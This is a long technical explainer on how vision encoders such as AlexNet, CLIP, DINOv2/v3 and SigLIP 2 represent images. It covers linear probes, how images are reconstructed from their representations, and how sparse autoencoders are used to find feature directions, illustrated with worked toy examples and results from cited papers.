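# Images and their feature representations: how the two are related, and why good representations are hard to learn

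## What is a feature representation of an image?

In computer vision, a feature representation of an image is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the pixels and then uses in their place. A colour photograph is already a list of numbers, with a red, green and blue brightness value for every pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, there are 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which most image files store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Almost none of these values means anything on its own. Turning the camera slightly to the right changes nearly all of them, even though the picture still shows the same dog on the same lawn. The representation is a far shorter list, and ideally its numbers change when the dog is replaced by a cat but stay the same when the camera moves.

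Everything a network outputs about an image depends on the image's feature representation, a shorter list of numbers that the network computes from the pixels. Modern networks label photographs very accurately, but a change to the pixels that a person can hardly see may move an image's representation in among those of images of something else. Researchers have studied for more than a decade why this happens and why training seldom produces a representation that orders images as people do.

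### Encoder, classifier and distance

The encoder is the part of the network that produces the representation. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write it as a function $R$ that maps an image $x$ of $d$ numbers to a vector $R(x)$ of $k$ numbers, with $k$ usually much smaller than $d$. A network computes in layers, and each layer works on the outputs, or activations, of the one before. By convention, $R(x)$ is the list of activations in the last layer before the output. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, *Modernising the Compressed-Domain Video Captioner* (2026) gives a representation length of 512 numbers for a version of CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, and 768 for Google's SigLIP 2. CLIP's representation therefore has one number for every 294 in the image, and SigLIP 2's has one for every 196.

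After the encoder comes a single simple step, a linear classifier. For each label $c$ it multiplies every number in the representation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot R(x) + b_c$$

The network outputs the label with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of features, which cannot, for example, single out the images in which exactly one of two features is present. If the labels are correct, the encoder has therefore already done the difficult processing. A linear probe tests for this. Researchers freeze an encoder, train only a new linear classifier on its representations, and measure accuracy on new images. High accuracy shows that the representation holds the information in an easily usable form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be missing or may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

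A feature is any property of the image that the representation encodes, either in one of its numbers or in a combination of several. A semantic feature is one that a person would recognise and name, such as fur or wheels. The representation distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their vectors, $\|R(x_1) - R(x_2)\|_2$. Many papers instead use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For vectors of length 1, both measures give the same ranking of images by nearness, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

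### A toy encoder

Take an image of four grey pixels and an encoder that computes two features from it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_1 = \frac{a+b+c+d}{4}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{a+c-b-d}{2}$$

Feature 1 is the mean brightness. Feature 2 is the average of the left column minus the average of the right. An image with 200 in both left pixels and 100 in both right pixels has the representation (150, 100).

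Adding 50 to $a$ and subtracting 50 from $c$ visibly changes the image, since the top left pixel becomes 250 and the bottom left 150. But $a + c$ stays the same, so neither feature changes and the representation distance is zero. The same is true for any amount $t$. This property is called invariance, which means that the representation stays the same when the image changes in a given way. Invariance can discard useful information. An image with 200s on top and 100s below has the representation (150, 0), and so does the same image upside down, so no classifier that uses only these two features, linear or otherwise, can distinguish a bright top from a bright bottom.

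Brightening only the left column by $t$ raises feature 1 by $t/2$ and feature 2 by $t$. The representation therefore moves about $1.12t$, while the image, as a point in four-dimensional pixel space, moves about $1.41t$. Sensitivity is the distance the representation moves per unit of distance the image moves, which is about 0.79 here. Brightening all four pixels by $t$ moves the image by $2t$ and the representation by only $t$, a sensitivity of 0.5. An encoder's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of change made to the image.

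Researchers who study deliberate changes to images set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. They may limit the change to each pixel, for example to 10 of 255 brightness levels, or limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. With a limit of 10 per pixel, raising both left pixels by 10 and lowering both right pixels by 10 shifts feature 2 by 20, the most possible. An adversarial example is an image changed within a small budget so that the network makes a mistake but a person still sees the same content.

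The toy encoder uses only weighted sums, so we can work out on paper what information it loses. Real encoders stack many non-linear layers, so finding out what they lose takes experiments, such as trying to rebuild images from their representations.

### From designed features to learned ones

Until about 2012, people mostly designed image features by hand. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) presented the best-known of these designs, SIFT. SIFT finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each by the directions in which brightness changes, measured relative to the point's size and orientation. Enlarging or rotating the image therefore changes the description little, and Lowe also reported reliable matching across changes in viewpoint and lighting. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), from 2005, apply a similar idea to the whole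 image. The method counts edge directions in each small block of pixels, then rescales the counts against neighbouring blocks so that differences in lighting largely cancel. For both methods, people chose in advance which changes in an image should have little effect on the features.

AlexNet learned its features by adjusting its parameters to predict image labels, without anyone specifying the features. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained this network of 60 million parameters on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. On test images, the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses 18.9% of the time, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier method. Other researchers soon found the features useful for tasks unrelated to the 1,000 classes.

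Labels are expensive, and two later families of encoders do without them. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the image gets the name whose vector is nearest to its own. Newer encoders do this far better. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy across eleven standard datasets of 65.3% for CLIP and 83.8% for a large version of Meta's Perception Encoder. Size explains only a small part of the gap, since a Perception Encoder of CLIP's size reached 79.7%.

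Meta's Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are the notable current CLIP-style models. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) reports that the Perception Encoder was trained on about 2.3 billion image-text pairs. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders as the visual part of chatbots, and versions of SigLIP 2 take the top nine places.

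The DINO family, also from Meta, uses no text. The original DINO was trained to give the same output for different crops of one photograph. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second task, in which the network must predict features for hidden patches of the image. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started from about 17 billion Instagram images and selected 1,689 million to cover subjects evenly. Their largest model has 6.7 billion parameters and outputs 4,096 numbers. It was trained without labels, but one training batch in ten consisted of ImageNet photographs, which matters when the model is tested on ImageNet. The families have begun to merge. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes an encoder that learns by imitating several others, and attributes much of its improvement to DINOv3.

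### What people ask of a representation

People want at least four things from a representation. A simple classifier should be able to predict an image's labels from it. Images with nearby representations should have similar content. Each feature should correspond to something people can name. Small, irrelevant changes to an image should not change its representation. An ideal list of meaningful features would meet all four requirements, but an encoder can fully meet one and barely meet another.

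Current encoders do best when a simple classifier predicts labels from their features. Bensaid and colleagues trained a linear probe on DINOv3 features and averaged its accuracy over the same eleven datasets. It reached 62.0% with one labelled image per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen. DINOv3 was trained without class names, so a handful of labelled examples per class was enough to classify flowers, aircraft and textures from features learned without them.

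Good probe results do not guarantee that images with nearby representations are alike, because distances depend on the scale of each feature, and a linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate for that scale. In the toy encoder, the striped image from before is at (150, 100), a darker copy is at (70, 100), and the mirror image of the original is at (150, −100). The darker copy is nearer to the original, at a distance of 80 compared with 200. Multiplying feature 1 by ten does not hurt a linear classifier, which can divide that feature's weight by ten. But the darker copy is then 800 away and the mirror image still 200, so the nearest neighbour changes from the image with the same pattern to the image with the same brightness.

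Something close to this happens in real encoders, at least among the vectors they compute for patches, which are small squares of the image. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found that in a mid-sized DINOv3, 2% of the directions hold 65% of the variation between patches, and that these directions form smooth waves across the image even when the input is pure noise. Classifiers trained on the model's vectors do well. But when Lin and colleagues grouped patches by cosine similarity to find the main object in a photograph, they located it in only 42.5% of images. Shrinking the few dominant directions, with no further training, raised that to 68.1%. The failure depends on which vectors one compares. Lin and colleagues used intermediate vectors inside the last layer, while Siméoni and colleagues used the final outputs of the largest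 DINOv3 and reached 66.1%, ahead of the original DINO.

Whole images pose a further difficulty because they can be alike in several ways. *Same Space or Not* (2026) gives encoders four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others because, for example, an object has moved. The view whose representation is least similar to the other three is taken as the encoder's answer. Nine versions of CLIP were right 19.0 to 21.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The change of camera angle probably shifts the representation more than the moved object does. That makes similarity between representations a poor guide to the layout of a room, though it may still be a good guide to whether the image shows a room.

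Both features in the toy encoder have names, brightness and left-right contrast. Replacing them with $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ turns and flips the axes, but every distance stays the same and a linear classifier performs exactly as before. Each number is now a blend of brightness and left-right contrast with no name of its own. Linear probes and nearest-neighbour tests therefore don't favour the axes with names. To see whether the features of a standard image classifier could be named, Engstrom and colleagues picked one number in the representation and adjusted an image until that number was as large as possible. The resulting images mostly looked meaningless or held abstract patterns that were hard to make out. Networks trained on perturbed images gave much more recognisable results.

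An encoder that gives every image the same vector is perfectly steady under small changes but useless, so steadiness only makes sense alongside the other demands on a representation. It also requires someone to decide which changes are irrelevant. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose nine everyday changes, including JPEG compression, blur and changes of brightness. They scaled all vectors to length 1 and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of every edited version of an image, so that 0 means no movement. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size, but under one kind of blur DINOv2 moved more, 0.146 against 0.108. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell most under a blur like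 that of frosted glass, from 68.4% to 59.0%. These changes all occur in ordinary image handling, and steadiness under them doesn't guarantee steadiness under changes that someone has chosen to do harm.

Siméoni and colleagues ran large versions of several encoders through tests of three of the four demands. Naming is the one they left out.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe (%) | Finding the same Oxford landmark by similarity (mean average precision) | Error score on corrupted images (lower is better) |
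|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 60.7 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.7 |

The DINOv3 team made these measurements itself, yet the Perception Encoder scores highest on ImageNet, where all four encoders are within two points of each other. At finding photographs of the same building, however, the Perception Encoder gets about half of DINOv3's score. This may be because few captions distinguish one old college front from another, so training on image-text pairs does little to make an encoder represent them differently.

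## How much of an image can be recovered from its representation?

The Perception Encoder may score low at matching buildings because its representation lacks the details of a college front, or because it holds them in a form that has little effect on the distance between representations. Researchers can find out directly what a representation holds by rebuilding the image from it, which they call inversion. They either search for an image whose representation matches the original's or train a second network to turn representations back into images.

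### Searching for an image that fits

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) searches for an image whose representation matches $R(x_0)$, the representation of a photograph $x_0$. The search uses only $R(x_0)$, not the photograph itself, and starts from an image of random noise. The encoder computes the representation of this image, and the squared distance between that and $R(x_0)$ measures how poor the fit is. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the change in this distance if that pixel were slightly brighter. The search changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then repeats the cycle hundreds of times. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout.

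With the toy encoder from the previous section, the search can match the target without recovering the original image. The target is (150, 100), the representation of the image with 200 in both left pixels and 100 in both right pixels. Suppose the noise image has 120 and 60 in its top row and 90 and 130 in its bottom row. The two left pixels have the same effect on both features, so the gradient always changes them by the same amount, and likewise for the two right pixels. The search ends with 215 and 65 in the top row and 185 and 135 in the bottom row. This image fits the target exactly, but it keeps the noise's differences between the top and bottom pixels in each column, because the encoder is invariant to them.

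To get rid of such leftovers, Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \frac{\|R(x)-R(x_0)\|^2}{\|R(x_0)\|^2} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} |x_{i,j}|^6 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is a pixel's brightness after subtracting the average, and a colour image has one such sum per colour. The first penalty keeps pixels within a normal range of brightness. The second grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. In the toy case, a weak smoothness penalty selects the smoothest image that fits, with 200s on the left and 100s on the right. The inversion looks perfect because the original happens to be that image. An image with 250 and 150 in its left column has the same representation, so the search would return the same result for it too.

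The penalty matters just as much in a real network. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how far a reconstruction's representation was from its target, as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of different photographs. At the last layer of AlexNet, the error was 5.3% with a weak smoothness penalty and 8.5% with one a hundred times stronger. Both fits are close, but the strong penalty gave images that were easier to make out. With a much weaker penalty, the fit was still very accurate, but the image hardly resembled a natural one. Such images are closely related to model metamers. In a follow-up paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. At every layer tested, people preferred some penalty to none, and for very deep layers they preferred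 a strong one.

The penalty therefore partly determines how a reconstruction looks, and a smooth background may come from the penalty rather than the representation. But these penalties contain no information about beaks or eyes, so if a beak appears in the reconstruction, it came from the representation.

### From SIFT and HOG to the last layer of AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi first inverted the hand-designed features. The error was 28% for HOG and 11% for a version of SIFT computed on a regular grid. HOG assigns each edge to a single direction. When they split each edge between neighbouring directions, as SIFT does, HOG's error also fell to 11%. The SIFT reconstructions still had considerably more detail. They attributed this to HOG's heavier rescaling of contrast, which discards more of the image. The error measures how closely the representations match, so reconstructions with the same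 error can differ in how closely they resemble the original image.

In AlexNet, the first few layers were almost exactly invertible. Reconstructions from all five convolutional layers, which process the image region by region, remained faithful to the particular photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. In the fully connected layers that follow, each activation depends on the whole image. From these layers, the search returned parts similar to those in the photograph but arranged differently. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo contained several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different places and sizes. Some parts were still identifiable in reconstructions from the last layer, which holds only the 1,000 class scores. This layer was also the easiest to fit, presumably because many different images produce nearly the same 1,000 numbers.

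Repeating the search from different noise shows which details a layer doesn't preserve, since whatever varies between the results has little effect on the representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with VGG-VD-16, a deeper network than AlexNet. When they reconstructed a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer, its legs were in slightly different positions each time. Every reconstruction of an abstract pattern kept the overall texture, but the corners, edges and colours of individual patches differed. In a reconstruction from a fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% too large. Exact layout is thus lost well before texture and parts are. These changes also had little effect on the label. With a suitable penalty, AlexNet gave most layers' reconstructions the same label as the original photograph more than 80% of the time.

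### Training a network to reconstruct

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder instead, a network that takes a representation as input and outputs an image. They computed representations for the ImageNet training photographs and adjusted the decoder to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. Each layer of AlexNet got its own decoder. The best possible decoder under this objective is

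$$D(r) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid R(x) = r\,]$$

which is the average of all natural images with representation $r$, weighted by how common they are. Anything these images share comes out sharp, and anything on which they differ comes out blurred. Training is slow, but afterwards a reconstruction takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

The decoder's reconstructions from AlexNet's fully connected layers, and even from the 1,000 class scores, were blurred, but they had the right colours and put large objects in roughly the right places. The search had lost both colour and position at this depth, although it worked from the same numbers. This is probably because colour and position change the scores only slightly. The search stops at an image whose representation is a few per cent off, and an error of that size can be larger than the difference between a red object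 and a green one. A decoder trained on more than a million photographs can learn to pick up such small differences. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the representation has lost the information. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), which builds on the decoder method, similarly cautions that the images reflect what a layer omits only if the decoder is powerful enough.

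A successful reconstruction can also mislead, because a decoder learns what photographs usually look like and can fill in details missing from the representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on HOG and SIFT features of greyscale images. The decoders still produced colour images, often with correctly green grass and blue sky, though they sometimes left people grey and gave some objects the wrong colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested AlexNet by recolouring a red apple in a photograph green and then blue, and the decoder recovered the colour from the class scores. Ordinary photographs contain few blue apples, so the blue must have come from the scores, which largely rules out the possibility that AlexNet's decoder was supplying the colour itself.

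They also estimated how much of the loss was due to AlexNet's training. The pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, where the representation shrinks from 9,216 numbers to 4,096. When they trained AlexNet's own layers along with the decoder, purely for reconstruction, the images improved greatly even though the representation stayed the same length. The standard AlexNet's representation could therefore have held much of the missing detail, but training on labels did not reward keeping it.

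Training objectives also affect how much of an image can be recovered from newer encoders. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on 115,000 everyday photographs. The two encoders have the same architecture, but Google trained SigLIP only to match images with text, and trained SigLIP 2 also to write captions, predict hidden patches and imitate its own outputs. Reconstructions from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals at every image size. Only SigLIP 2 was trained on text in many languages, but that seems unlikely to explain much of the gap in visual detail.

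These decoders received far more than a single summary vector. They had 768 numbers for each of 196 patches, or 150,528 in all, as many as the pixel values of a 224 by 224 color image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) also rebuilds images from patch vectors, in this case those of a frozen DINOv2. Its decoder matched or beat the autoencoder used in Stable Diffusion, which was built for reconstruction, on a score called rFID. This score compares the overall statistics of the originals and the reconstructions, so a decoder is penalized little for inventing plausible fur. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports better reconstructions from combining several of an encoder's last layers, which suggests that the final layer alone loses some detail still present in the layers just before it.

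### Adding noise before inverting

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) asked how precisely one has to know a representation to recover the image. For each of 64 ImageNet photographs, they computed the activations at a chosen layer, added random noise, and searched for an image that fitted the noisy activations. They measured the effect of the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations. They counted an image as recovered if its pixels were within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original's. To move the activations a correlation distance of $c$, the noise needs a variance of about $1/(1-c)^2 - 1$ times that of the activations, which is about ten times at $c = 0.7$.

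The table gives the largest disturbance from which the image could still be recovered, averaged over images, for the first layer in each of VGG19's five convolutional blocks. The layer sizes are for a 224 by 224 image, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Where the noise was added | Numbers per image | Largest disturbance tolerated | Noise variance relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
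| Pixels | 150,528 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Block 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 | 27 |
| Block 2 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Block 3 | 802,816 | 0.73 | 13 |
| Block 4 | 401,408 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Block 5 | 100,352 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

Redundancy probably explains most of this. Block 1 has 21 numbers for every pixel value, so many activations carry overlapping information. Independent errors in them tend to cancel. Block 5 has fewer numbers than the image. Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more numbers generally tolerated more noise, although the relationship weakened in deeper layers.

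The pixel row checks the effect of the natural-image penalty. Instead of a smoothness term, Onoo and colleagues generated each candidate image with an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking images. That network can remove noise by itself, and it tolerated a disturbance of 0.32 when they added noise directly to the pixels. The first three blocks tolerated far more, so their robustness cannot come from the image generator alone. Block 4 tolerated only slightly more than the pixels, with large differences between images, and block 5 tolerated less. DINOv2 tolerated heavy noise in its early and middle layers, while CLIP did so only in its early layers, where inversions also often collapsed into a single flat colour.

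Onoo and colleagues conclude that a region of vectors, rather than a single point, represents an image. They propose defining a representation as the set of all vectors from which a chosen procedure can recover the image. This definition is reasonable if the goal is recovery, but most vectors in such a region are not produced by any image. The possible images cannot fill the 3.2 million dimensions of block 1, and the encoder still assigns exactly one vector to each image. The network's next layer may also process a noisy vector differently from the original.

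### Information that is present but not used

A reconstruction shows that some procedure can extract the information, but that procedure may be a large network trained only for this purpose. A linear probe is a stricter test, because it shows that a weighted sum of the features is enough. Neither test shows whether the network's own classifier uses the information. In the toy encoder, a classifier that separates images with a bright left side from images with a bright right side can give feature 1 a weight of zero. Mean brightness is then easy to read from the representation but has no effect on the label.

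Real classifiers have a lot of room for information they don't use. AlexNet's final step computes 1,000 scores as weighted sums of 4,096 numbers, so the representation can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score. A decoder can still use whatever is encoded along those directions. Information that does affect the scores may still not affect the label, which depends only on the highest score. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five highest class scores to zero, the decoder could still reconstruct the image well from the other 995. Most of the recoverable information was in the small differences among classes that the network scored as very unlikely.

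To find out whether a classifier uses a piece of information, one has to change that information and see whether the output changes. AlexNet uses colour in at least some cases, since recolouring the apple affected its classification. Allakhverdov and colleagues changed the representation instead of the image. They found one fixed linear operation on SigLIP 2's patch vectors that swaps red and blue in the reconstructed image, even for photographs they had not used to find it. The representation therefore encodes colour in a simple form, but the experiment did not test what a classifier does with it.

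## How are meaningful features arranged inside a representation?

Many researchers think that encoders represent most features about as simply as SigLIP 2 seems to represent colour, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible vectors. They call this the linear representation hypothesis:

$$R(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, a vector of length 1, and $z_k$ is how strongly the feature is present in the image $x$. A photograph of a brown rabbit on a lawn might have large values of $z_k$ for "rabbit", "brown" and "grass" and zero for almost every other feature.

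### More features than dimensions

Any vector can be written as a sum of directions, so the hypothesis is trivial without further conditions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give three: there are many more directions than the representation has numbers, any two directions are nearly at right angles (so $|d_i \cdot d_j|$ is small), and only a few of the $z_k$ are nonzero for any one image. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the hypothesis also includes the claim that people can understand the features, which these conditions do not guarantee.

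In superposition, a representation encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but it can fit a huge number that are nearly so. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Among 32,000 random directions, which form about 512 million pairs, the pair with the most overlap would have a cosine of only about 0.2.

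Superposition helps explain why a single neuron, meaning one number in the representation, often responds to unrelated things. Suppose a representation has two numbers but encodes three features: fur along (1, 0), wheels along (0, 1) and water along (0.6, 0.8). The second number is then 1 for wheels and 0.8 for water, so the images that raise it most will include both cars and lakes. Neurons can also mix meanings without superposition, as in the toy encoder with turned axes, because nothing in training makes features line up with single numbers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that a neuron that seems to mix meanings may respond to one consistent pattern for which people have no word.

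### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

If neurons are the wrong place to look for features, researchers have to find the directions some other way. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rewrite a frozen encoder's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. It has an encoder and a decoder of its own:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

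The vector $r$ is the representation of an image or one patch, and $\hat{r}$ is its approximate reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is roughly the average of the data, so the directions describe how $r$ differs from that average.

The function $\sigma$ and the training loss keep most of $z$ at zero. In the ReLU version, $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises $\|r - \hat{r}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$, where the second term penalises every active feature. The Top-K version keeps only the $k$ largest values and needs no penalty.

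With the three features from before, the vector (1.2, 1.6) equals water at strength 2, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). It also equals fur at strength 1.2 plus wheels at strength 1.6. For any $t$ between 0 and 2, water at strength $t$, fur at $1.2 - 0.6t$ and wheels at $1.6 - 0.8t$ give the same vector, so reconstruction error cannot be used to choose between these combinations. The sum of the strengths is $2.8 - 0.4t$, which is smallest at $t = 2$, when only water remains. This combination also uses the fewest features.

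The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction. Here that gives 2 for water, but also 1.2 for fur and 1.6 for wheels, although neither is present. This unwanted change in one feature's reading, caused by another active feature with an overlapping direction, is called interference. A Top-K rule with $k = 1$ removes it here by keeping only the largest reading.

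### Is the sparsest reading the meaningful one?

The sparse reading is correct if the image shows a lake but wrong if it shows a dog in a car, and the mistake can't be detected from the vector alone. Sparsity is a reasonable guess when most images contain few of the features. But the preference for sparsity also affects which directions the autoencoder learns for its dictionary. If dogs often appeared in cars, learning a single "dog in a car" direction would lower the penalty further. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list this merging of features among the known failures in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One concept may also split across several directions, or a general feature may stop responding to cases that a more specialised one covers.

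Testing whether sparsity recovers the right features requires data whose true features are known. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues generated such data in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026). Each sample had 20 active features, an "image" vector and a "text" vector. They scored how well the activity of the learned features matched that of the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. A standard sparse autoencoder scored about 0.82 when the shared features had different directions in images and text. When the directions were identical, it scored only 0.29, even though it explained at least 99% of the variation in the vectors. Adding a training term that rewarded similar features for matching images and text raised this score to 0.52, with equally good reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data almost perfectly even when its learned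 features are largely wrong, and sparsity may need to be combined with other knowledge about the data.

Geometry limits what the method can find even with ideal training. In the ReLU version, a learned feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and prove that one feature can isolate it only if such a boundary separates all its examples from all the others. Several features that must be active together can isolate any concept whose convex hull, the smallest convex shape around its examples, contains no other examples. But if rabbits lie in the middle of the other animals, no such combination can pick out "animals other than rabbits".

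### What different tasks use in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a mid-sized DINOv2, using 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 computes a vector of 768 numbers for each of an image's 256 patches. It also computes five vectors that don't correspond to any patch. One is a summary vector, and the other four are "registers", which give the network a place to store information about the whole image. The autoencoder learned a dictionary of 32,000 directions, of which about eight were active for each vector, and it explained more than 88% of the variation in the vectors. Repeated training runs often give different dictionaries, so Fel and colleagues made the results more stable by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real vectors.

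They then trained linear probes for three tasks. Because a probe's score is a weighted sum, it splits into one contribution per direction:

$$w \cdot \hat{r} \approx \sum_k z_k\,(w \cdot d_k)$$

The importance of a direction for a task is its average strength multiplied by $w \cdot d_k$.

Classification used the widest range of directions. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important directions was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Its activity vanished when the animal was removed from the picture, so it was not simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They can arise because each patch vector draws on the whole image, so the vector for a patch of grass can encode the presence of a nearby rabbit. A heat map of such a feature would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the grass.

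For segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, all of the 50 most important directions were active along the outlines of objects. For depth estimation, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from photographs, for example by blurring away shadows, and recorded which directions responded. Most of the important directions fell into three groups, which depended respectively on perspective lines, shadows and changes from sharp to smooth texture, although some responded to several cues. Hundreds of directions were active only in the registers and seemed to encode properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or lens distortion.

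A linear probe can use such specific features in DINOv2 even though the model's training included no depth measurements or outlines. However, people named the features by looking at examples, and the importance scores apply only to these probes, since a different probe might rely on other directions.

### Regions between prototypes

The DINOv2 dictionary fits the hypothesis only in part. Its directions overlapped more than random ones, and the 100 most important for a task overlapped more than a random selection did. Some pairs were nearly opposite, such as the directions for white and black shirts. This is a mild exception, because the strengths $z_k$ cannot be negative, so a single axis from black to white takes two directions. Three other directions were active across the whole dataset, which conflicts with sparsity. They encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the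 image. The autoencoder may cause some of the overlap because, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, minimising reconstruction error favours placing many directions where the vectors vary most.

They propose that a patch vector is instead a sum of mixtures:

$$r = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j} z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for each } i$$

Each group $i$ covers one kind of property, such as animal, colour or texture, and the $a_{ij}$ are its prototypes. Only a few groups, those in $S$, are active for a given patch. For example, a patch's animal might be mostly rabbit, its colour mostly brown and its texture mostly fluffy. The weights in each group add up to 1, so each group's mixture lies in the region between its prototypes.

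Suppose the rabbit prototype is (4, 0) and the cat prototype is (0, 4). A mixture of 75% rabbit and 25% cat is then (3, 1). The most rabbit-like vector possible is (4, 0), and (8, 0) lies outside the region of possible mixtures. If "rabbit" were a direction instead, (8, 0) would mean twice as much rabbit as (4, 0). So if features are prototypes, researchers who edit a representation by pushing it further along a direction would at some point stop making it more rabbit-like.

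Part of the argument comes from the network's design. Attention, the step that passes information between patches, has several "heads". Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network adds these outputs together, producing a sum of mixtures. But a full layer also adds its input vector and the output of another small network, so the design does not guarantee that the final representation has the same structure.

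The experimental evidence is weaker. A straight line between two patch vectors quickly leaves the area where real vectors lie, whereas a path through neighbouring real vectors stays close to them. The path stays close almost by construction. The straight line's departure can also happen without prototypes, because halfway between two sparse vectors the features of both are active at half strength, which is also unusual. Fel and colleagues also rebuilt an image's patch vectors from only ten prototypes, with lower error than their sparse autoencoder, but they fitted the prototypes to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. They call the evidence preliminary. They also prove that one layer's vectors generally do not determine the groups, because different sets of regions can add up to the same total.

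### Local and whole-image features in CLIP

A feature named "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to a patch of fur, so its name doesn't establish how much of the image it depends on. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this for sparse autoencoder features in CLIP by comparing two crops of the same photograph, one shifted one patch down and to the right. Where the crops overlap, the patches have identical pixels, and only their position in the crop and a strip of surroundings differ. A feature that depends only on the patch itself should therefore be active on the same patches in both crops. For each feature, they computed how far its activity would have to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, and averaged this distance over the five photographs that activated the feature most.

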